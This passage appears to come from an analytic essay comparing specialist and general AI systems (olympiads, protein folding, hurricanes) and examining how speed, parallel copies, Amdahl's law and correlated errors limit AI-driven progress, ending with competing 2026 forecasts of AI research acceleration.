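At the 2024 olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600 with the normal limit of 50 submissions per problem, around the middle of the field. Choosing 50 programs at random would have scored 156. When OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems and limit, it scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

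Specialisation added 541 points to o1's rating. Concentrating its training on programming added 134, and the other 407 came from the selection strategy, which relied on the kind of human knowledge Sutton had in mind. The newer model, o3, learned a similar strategy for itself. When it couldn't easily verify a fast program, it often wrote a slow but simple one and compared their outputs.

The comparison shows that a specialist's lead can last less than the time between two generations of general models. It doesn't rule out that generality reduces performance, because OpenAI used more computing power to train o3 than o1, and a version of o3 with the specialist's extra training on programming might have done even better.

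Hand-designed strategies remained useful for weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a similar system of grouping and ranking to bring the open model gpt-oss-120b to gold-medal level at the 2025 informatics olympiad. By 2026 such strategies were less tied to one subject. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes a workflow of solving, reviewing, note-taking and verification. Using this workflow, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 600 out of 600 at the 2026 informatics olympiad, solved all six problems at the mathematical olympiad, and scored 30 out of 30 in physics and 97.2 out of 100 in chemistry.

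### The mathematical olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad has six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind tested two specialized systems on the 2024 problems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), they solved four problems and scored 28 points, one point below the gold-medal threshold. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

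A year later, a version of Google DeepMind's general model Gemini scored 35. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that it worked from the original wording of the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the time limit. Its developers had given it extra training in mathematics, a collection of good solutions and some general advice on IMO problems, so it wasn't a pure generalist.

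In 2026 language models reached the maximum score of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported a perfect score for dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* adds that Huawei also announced a perfect score. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), which used its own strict grading, found that Claude Fable 5 also solved all six problems. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports an official score of 30 for a system based on NVIDIA's Nemotron models and trained specifically for olympiad mathematics.

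The problems change each year, so some of the rise could be due to an easier contest. But the gold-medal threshold was 29 in both 2024 and 2026, which suggests the two contests were about equally hard for people. The Nemotron result isn't a controlled comparison either, because Nemotron's rivals may have used larger models and more computing power.

General models have also done well in formal proof, which was AlphaProof's speciality. PutnamBench contains 672 problems from a university mathematics contest, rewritten for proof checkers. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* reports that its workflow solved all 672, compared with 658 for Mistral Prover. Specialists may still be faster at certain kinds of problem, since AlphaGeometry 2 solved the 2024 geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version. But neither it nor AlphaProof solved the two combinatorics problems.

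### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Goldfeder and colleagues use predicting these shapes as their main example of successful specialisation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 far surpassed earlier systems in a 2020 contest to predict unpublished structures.

Liu and colleagues compared specialists with four general models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). They asked each model to write out, without tools, the position of one carbon atom in every amino acid for 180 proteins. They scored each prediction from 0 to 1 by how closely its shape matched the real one. A score above 0.5 usually means the overall fold is right.

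| System | FoldBench proteins | CASP16 proteins | Proteins published in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random chain of atoms | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.138 |
| Best general model on each set | 0.213 | 0.224 | 0.198 |
| ESMFold, a specialist | 0.841 | 0.750 | 0.902 |
| Calpha, a combined system | 0.821 | 0.667 | 0.909 |

The general models were barely better than chance. They nearly always produced a readable file, so the format wasn't the main difficulty. An agent with tools could run ESMFold, but then the specialized model would be making the prediction.

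Calpha combines the two approaches. A specialist network reads the protein, the language model Qwen processes the result, and another specialist network turns Qwen's internal activity into a structure. Users can ask for a structure in ordinary English. But when Liu and colleagues connected the specialist networks directly, without Qwen, the average scores on their full test sets rose slightly, from 0.808, 0.635 and 0.900 to 0.822, 0.682 and 0.917. The gap was largest for long proteins. The two versions were trained differently, so removing Qwen may not explain the whole gap. Still, there is no sign yet that Qwen's general knowledge makes the structures more accurate.

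General models do much better on questions about proteins that require words instead of coordinates. In *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, Mungall and Joachimiak (2026) gave models enzyme sequences and asked whether each enzyme was active. In some sequences they had replaced an amino acid that the enzyme probably needs to work, and in others they had made the same kind of change somewhere unimportant. Claude Fable 5.2 called all 58 enzymes with the harmless change active, but only 3 of the 58 with the damaging change. The older Claude Opus 4.6, run at a lower effort setting, called 50 enzymes with the harmless change active and 45 with the damaging change, so it could hardly tell the difference.

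Mungall and Joachimiak didn't test any specialist tools on these questions, but they cite a benchmark of 276 tasks in which models ranked protein variants. The best general model beat most specialists that used only the sequence, but not the leading specialist. *VibeProteinBench* (2026) found that the benefits of specialised training didn't carry over evenly to recognition tasks posed in ordinary language.

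### Hurricanes

Google DeepMind's specialized hurricane model has done very well against other specialized models. In 2025, its first Atlantic season in use at the US National Hurricane Center, it predicted storms' paths better than the leading conventional models, which simulate the physics of the atmosphere.

It competed only with other specialised systems, so its success shows how much specialisation can achieve but not how far a general system would fall behind. A language model could read the forecast and explain it to a mayor who has to decide whether to evacuate a town. But to produce the forecast, the model would have to work out how the winds, temperatures and pressures across a huge region affect one another.

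### Where specialists still lead

General models caught up with narrow systems in mathematics and programming, where problems and solutions are written as text and a model can break a long problem into steps, write them out and check them. Developers can also reward correct answers automatically. Chess has exact rules and a clear winner, so its results can be checked automatically too, but Stockfish is still far stronger than any language model. Automatic checking therefore isn't enough for a generalist to catch up. Stockfish is strong because it evaluates millions of positions with little computation for each, whereas a language model performs billions of operations to write a single token.

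Specialized systems outperform general ones where the task requires a vast number of quick, similar calculations, as in chess, or depends on many measurements at once, as in protein folding and weather forecasting. They also tend to have plenty of data for their exact task. AlphaZero could generate as many games as it needed, and developers of protein and weather models have large collections of known protein structures and past weather observations. As the example with one parameter shows, a system with plenty of data on its own task gains less from sharing with others.

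The results on proteins fit this explanation, since general models do well within the same field when they can reason about a sequence in words, and fail when they have to produce coordinates. But differences in effort could also explain the results. AI companies have worked much harder on mathematics and programming than on protein folding, so their "general" models are partly specialists in those subjects. If a company trained a leading model as intensively on protein structures, the gap might shrink or disappear.

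Even then, the general model might still take more computation to run. Calpha runs a language model with nine billion parameters in addition to its specialist networks, which have about three billion each, and the language model does not make its predictions more accurate. A laboratory that needs structures for a million proteins would have little reason to use the extra computation, but a biologist who wants to discuss one protein might find it worthwhile.

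## What speed and scale add

A computer system may get more done than a person even if it is no better at any single step, because it works faster or because thousands of copies work at once. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways in which a mind could far exceed the human level:

- **Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
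- **Collective superintelligence** is a large group of minds that together far outperform any existing person or organisation across many fields.
- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and also vastly better at thinking. Bostrom compares its advantage over people to people's advantage over other animals.

Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) could eventually build the others, but hardware alone doesn't supply all three. Faster chips make an existing system faster, and more chips can run more copies of it, but neither improves its way of thinking. Memory can also help with any of the three.

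### Clock rates and thinking speed

A neuron can fire about 200 times a second, while a processor's clock ticks about 3 billion times a second, or 15 million times as often. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* mentions a similar comparison with a factor of 25 million. These ratios alone don't show that a digital mind would think millions of times faster than a person.

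But a tick and a firing neuron are very different steps. In one tick, a processor core does a few simple operations, such as adding two numbers. In the brain, about 100 billion neurons work at the same time and exchange signals through some 100 trillion connections. If each connection carries three signals a second and a computer needs one operation to imitate each signal, one second of brain activity would take 3 × 10¹⁴ operations. A single core doing 3 billion operations a second would need 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. An AI chip whose clock is no faster would need only 0.3 seconds, because it does many more operations in parallel, for a total of 10¹⁵ a second.

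Even this calculation doesn't show how fast a computer would think, since nobody knows how many operations a thought requires. *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist* (Knight Lee, 2024) points out that the brain has enormous computing power, yet people struggle to add 3,141,593 and 2,718,282 in their heads. We faced no evolutionary pressure to be good at this. Lee suspects that people are also very inefficient at engineering but haven't noticed, because every other animal is worse.

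A better measure is how long each system takes to finish the same task to the same standard, including time spent correcting mistakes. The ratio between their times will differ from task to task. A language model that writes 60 tokens a second produces about 45 words a second, roughly 17 times as many as a person giving a talk. But Google DeepMind's AlphaProof took up to three days on some problems from the 2024 mathematical olympiad, much longer than the contestants took.

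### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people act, perceive and think at about 10 bits per second. They count only differences that matter to the task, so it makes no difference how hard a typist hits a key. A fast typist produces two words a second. At five characters per word and about one bit per character, because English is so predictable, this comes to 10 bits per second. Their other figures are mostly within a factor of five:

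| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The Rubik's cube shows that slow fingers are not the main cause. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a champion took in the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, before starting to solve it. That is 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or about 11.8 bits per second.

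The senses take in about a billion bits per second, 100 million times as much as people use. Zheng and Meister attribute much of this gap to the brain's inability to pursue several lines of thought at once. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and that why they can't is a deep mystery. Computers don't have this limit, since an operator with enough chips can run 1,000 copies of a model.

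The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though Sauerbrei found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Paradromics, which develops brain implants and so has an interest in the question, calculates that posture alone requires about 465 bits per second. It assumes 14 groups of joints, each with 10 possible positions, measured 10 times a second. The result is probably too high, because joints move together and a knee's position now is a good guide to its position a tenth of a second later. Zheng and Meister allow for the same kind of predictability when they count one bit per letter instead of nearly five.

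Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts the figure of 10 bits per second but interprets it as the rate at which people make high-level choices, not the rate at which the brain works. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions a second, such as which face to turn, but each turn requires precise control of many muscles. A short sentence can also convey a lot because the listener already knows the language and the situation. Jiang adds that a faster stream of inner thought remains possible, since the existing measurements all rely on behaviour.

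The figure also does not measure how much thought goes into a choice. Picking one of 35 legal chess moves conveys about 5 bits. A grandmaster who spends ten minutes on a move therefore produces less than 0.01 bits per second, a thousandth of the typist's rate, while thinking much harder.

Zheng and Meister's estimate doesn't support their prediction that machines will excel at every task people now do simply because computing power doubles every two years. Choosing faster helps only if the choices are good, and the general models tested on writing out protein structures did barely better than chance despite running on some of the fastest hardware in the world.

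By their estimate, someone who absorbed 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. The language model Chinchilla learned from 1.4 trillion tokens of text, which would take a person about 8,000 years to read at 250 words a minute. People learn to speak from far less language, so a model's large memory partly makes up for less efficient learning. But once a company has trained a model, it can copy everything the model has learned onto another computer, whereas every new doctor has to spend years in medical school.

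### Amdahl's law

Speeding up part of a project leaves the rest as slow as before. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point about computers in 1967, and engineers now express it as

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where *p* is the share of the original time that the faster part took, *s* is how many times faster that part becomes, and *S* is the speed-up of the whole project.

Suppose a project takes 100 days and an AI can do 90 days of the work 1,000 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to about two hours, but the other 10 days remain. The project now takes 10.09 days, so it is about 9.9 times faster. An AI that was only 10 times faster would make the project 5.3 times faster, and an infinitely fast one could not make it more than 10 times faster.

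The table applies a 1,000-fold speed-up to three kinds of project. The shares are invented, since the real ones vary from project to project.

| Project | Share that speeds up | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | 99% | 91 times |
| Writing software for many customers | 80% | 5 times |
| Developing a drug | 30% | 1.4 times |

Mathematics benefits most because it consists almost entirely of thought and calculation. A computer can check a formal proof, though people still need time to read and understand it. In software, an AI can write and test code quickly, but a company may still have to wait for customers to try a new feature and report problems. In drug development, cells take time to grow, and researchers must follow patients for five years to learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks over that period.

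The formula applies to a fixed list of steps, and better thinking can change the list. Suppose a laboratory alternates a week of planning with a week of experiments, ten times. Instant planning cuts the project from 20 weeks to 10. If the AI also plans so well that four rounds of experiments are enough, the project takes four weeks. Laboratories can also sometimes run experiments in parallel. So a fast thinker can save more time than the formula implies, but only if the extra thinking is good enough to replace observations.

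*Limits to Learning*, an essay on the website GreaterWrong, argues that thinking often can't replace gathering data. The Go program AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human experience within days, but it could generate unlimited data by playing against itself. An AI studying how a new material ages can't generate its data this way. The essay asks whether readers would prefer an IQ of 200 or immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years. Most scientists would surely find the papers more useful, but producing them would take fifty years of research.

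Lee makes a similar argument about long-term strategy, which people can judge only by waiting years to see how a decision turns out. A commenter, Seth Herd, replied that people learn strategy mainly from other people's successes and failures, and that an AI can study those records faster. Lee accepted this but warned that the records are biased, because people prefer to tell stories that are surprising or that confirm their beliefs. Reading more of the records doesn't correct this bias, because most of them share it.

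### A year of thought in a day

Branwen's essay tests the value of speed with a room from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*. People inside live through a year while a day passes outside. Branwen finds few good uses for the room, though it seems very powerful. The people inside can't communicate with anyone outside or fetch anything they forgot, and they come out a year older. A researcher whose laptop breaks may lose the whole year, and a group that starts from a bad idea has no outsider to point it out.

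The room is best suited to urgent, self-contained work. A hedge fund could send in its analysts with a copy of the market data, or Google could send in programmers to fix a year's worth of bugs. Branwen also suggests ageing wine and cheese in the room. But when the programmers came out, Google would still have to review and test their work and deliver it to customers. A world with such rooms would have occasional bursts of progress but would look much like ours.

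This might seem to show that a very fast AI would not change much either. Branwen's reply is that sceptics who think so are picturing an AI locked in the room, while a real one would have several advantages:

- It could use the internet. At 365 times human speed, a page that loads in one second would seem to take six minutes, but that is much better than waiting up to a year.
- While waiting, it could work on something else or slow down.
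- It could obtain data, equipment and help from outside.
- It wouldn't age, so it could spend what felt like decades earning twelve doctorates.

The reply is convincing about isolation and ageing, which are problems for the people in the room, not problems with speed itself. But it doesn't remove the limit in Amdahl's law. The AI could plan other drug trials while one was running, but the patients in that trial would recover no sooner.

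Branwen also applies Amdahl's law to people who use AI tools. As the tools get faster, the person's share of the working time approaches 100%. An accountant who spends an hour interpreting a spreadsheet gains almost nothing if the calculation takes a thousandth of a second instead of a tenth. At that point, the only way to speed up the work is to replace or bypass the accountant. If a general AI used the tools at least as well as people do, it would therefore have an economic advantage over people with the same tools, even if it never matched the tools at their own tasks.

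### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A language model usually does better when developers give it more time on a single attempt or let it make many attempts. OpenAI reported in 2024 that each doubling of its model o1's reasoning time raised its accuracy on difficult mathematics problems by roughly the same amount. On the AIME, an American mathematics contest, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each. Choosing the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and using a learned score to choose from 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

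More time to reason doesn't always help. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues gave models simple counting questions with irrelevant details added. In one, someone has an apple and an orange, and the question includes a probability that doesn't affect how many fruits there are. Some models did worse when they reasoned for longer, because they tried to use the irrelevant details.

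When a model makes many attempts at a problem, the difficulty is picking out a correct one. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that an open model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt each, and 56% with at least one of 250 attempts. The extra successes were usable because tests can identify a working program. On math problems without a checker, the share with at least one right answer kept rising up to 10,000 attempts, but choosing the most common answer stopped becoming more accurate after a few hundred.

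OpenAI's o1-ioi had the same difficulty at the 2024 programming olympiad. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, its score rose from 213 to 362, enough for a gold medal. The system had generated programs good enough for gold but failed to select them when limited to 50 submissions.

### Copies that share errors

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Suppose instead that the model has a 2% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 1%, but 300 attempts at each problem will solve only about half of them, and more attempts will not solve the rest.

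Copies of a model have the same training and therefore many of the same blind spots. Statisticians can express the effect on an average of estimates by calculating how many independent minds a group is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of copies and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between their errors. If *ρ* is 0, a thousand copies are equivalent to a thousand independent minds. If *ρ* is 0.3, they are equivalent to 1,000 / 300.7, or about 3.3 independent minds. A million copies would add hardly anything, because the result can never exceed 1/*ρ*.

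Using models from different companies does less to prevent shared errors than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

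People share errors too. For decades most geologists rejected the idea that continents move. But human scientists differ in education, experience and temperament, and some gain a reputation by proving the majority wrong. Developers can give copies of an AI different information, instructions and tools, which should make their errors less similar. They can also use an outside check, such as a proof checker or an experiment. This catches a shared mistake but can't supply an idea that none of the copies had.

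### Teams of agents and the search for a new enzyme

Shared errors matter less when agents divide a job than when they all attempt the same one. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with teams under equal conditions. On a financial analysis task that the agents could split into parts, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent, because the teams spent effort on communication that a single agent didn't need. Newer agents may coordinate better, but they can't do dependent steps in parallel.

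In September 2026 Anthropic described a search for unusual systems containing reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The search was well suited to a large team. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that an ordinary search program sorts sequences by features researchers chose in advance, so it misses systems that are unusual in ways they didn't expect. An expert might notice these, but no expert has time to inspect billions of sequences.

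Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reports that the researchers set about 950 agents to work. The search lasted 21 hours, which comes to nearly 20,000 agent-hours, or about ten years of full-time work if an agent gets as much done in an hour as a person. It went roughly as follows:

1. The agents surveyed the surroundings of reverse transcriptase genes across 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins.
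2. They identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026).
3. While looking directly at the DNA of one group, from unusually large viruses that infect bacteria, Claude noticed a series of repeated units, each about 200 letters long, and a partner gene beside them.
4. The researchers found that the repeats were highly active when such a virus infected *Staphylococcus* bacteria.

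The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that the company's scientists gave "only high-level direction". Nobody yet knew what the system did, so its usefulness was unclear. Determining its function requires laboratory experiments, which 950 agents can't finish in a day.

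The discovery may not have been new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them (The Irish Times, 2026, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

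If Anthropic is right, two groups found the same thing independently, which is common in science, and the agents still did in a day what would have taken people far longer. If people steered the agents towards the right enzymes, the scale of the search contributed less than it seems. The full instructions and the agents' records would largely settle whether they did. Yoon and colleagues report that, according to the records, Claude spotted the repeats by reading the DNA itself. This is good evidence that Claude noticed the anomaly, but it doesn't establish who decided where to look.

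### Can more of the same become something different?

Some critics of the idea of superintelligence argue that speed, memory and copies add capacity without changing the kind of intelligence. A faster system performs the same operations sooner, and a team of copies does what a team of people could do with more time. On this view, what Bostrom calls a speed or collective superintelligence could explain any of its discoveries to a person with enough time and background.

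The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave a good reason in 1993 to think that speed alone doesn't change the kind of mind. He asked whether running a dog's mind very fast for a thousand years would ever produce a human insight. It probably wouldn't, because the dog would still lack language.

But "enough time" can be longer than anyone lives. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to settle whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple (whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 for which a² + b² = c²) is all one colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. Each step of the proof is simple, but the whole proof takes up 200 terabytes, or 68 gigabytes when compressed. At 45 bits per second, the fastest reading rate in Zheng and Meister's table, a person would need almost 400 years to read even the compressed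 version.

The program behind this proof was not a new kind of mind, so the critics are right that reaching further doesn't require one. But that doesn't mean people could have reached the same results. A person could in principle run a chess engine with pencil and paper, but at one instruction a second, they would need about 95 years to do what a 3-gigahertz core does in one second.

For most practical purposes, what a system can achieve matters more than whether its intelligence is of a new kind. Someone who needs a cure has no reason to care whether a large team of people could have found it in ten thousand years. But the kind of intelligence does matter for predicting where more computation will help. More computation helps when a system's method would eventually succeed, as in the colouring problem, and is wasted when the method can't succeed, as with Vinge's dog or with a model on the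 half of its problems it has no chance of solving.

### How fast the rest of the world moves

In Amdahl's terms, AI forecasters disagree partly about how much of human activity an AI can speed up. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compared AI with electricity and the internet.

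Kapoor and his co-authors give the example of medicine. Even if AI discovers drugs much faster, clinical trials still take years because of regulations and the need to protect patients. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and whether regulators could work differently, so they don't regard this limit as fixed. People can therefore shorten this stage, but that takes political and institutional work as well as intelligence.

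The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the authors predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. With such a system, a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the author who expected the fastest progress gave the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

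The main reason for the change was a report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, AI would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. Before the report, the chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026 had been less than 4% under their most aggressive model.

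They stress that this is much more impressive than making researchers 1.7 times as productive. AI research also requires experiments that use a great deal of computing time. If the researchers' own work and the experiments each took half the time, Amdahl's law implies that the researchers would have to work about 5.7 times as fast to make the whole process 1.7 times as fast.

However, the estimate is uncertain because it depends on how difficult the tests are assumed to be. *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace when it varied this assumption. If AI still accounted for 80% of the acceleration, the lowest figure would mean that it had sped up progress by only 8%. METR also concluded that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits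 the supporting evidence.

Both groups could be right about their main subject. AI research takes place inside a few companies that can adopt a new tool overnight, while hospitals, courts and schools cannot. AI might therefore transform AI research in 2027 and still take decades to transform medicine. The groups do disagree about research. Kapoor and his co-authors see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked results and open-ended ones, and cite the experiment Kapoor took part in, where graders rejected the agents' papers. METR's index combines tests that mostly have clear goals and checkable results, so it would show rapid progress whether or not AI was getting better at open-ended research. Lifland and colleagues' forecast depends on AI also acquiring good research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. More speed or more copies would supply that only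 if the models already had some of it.
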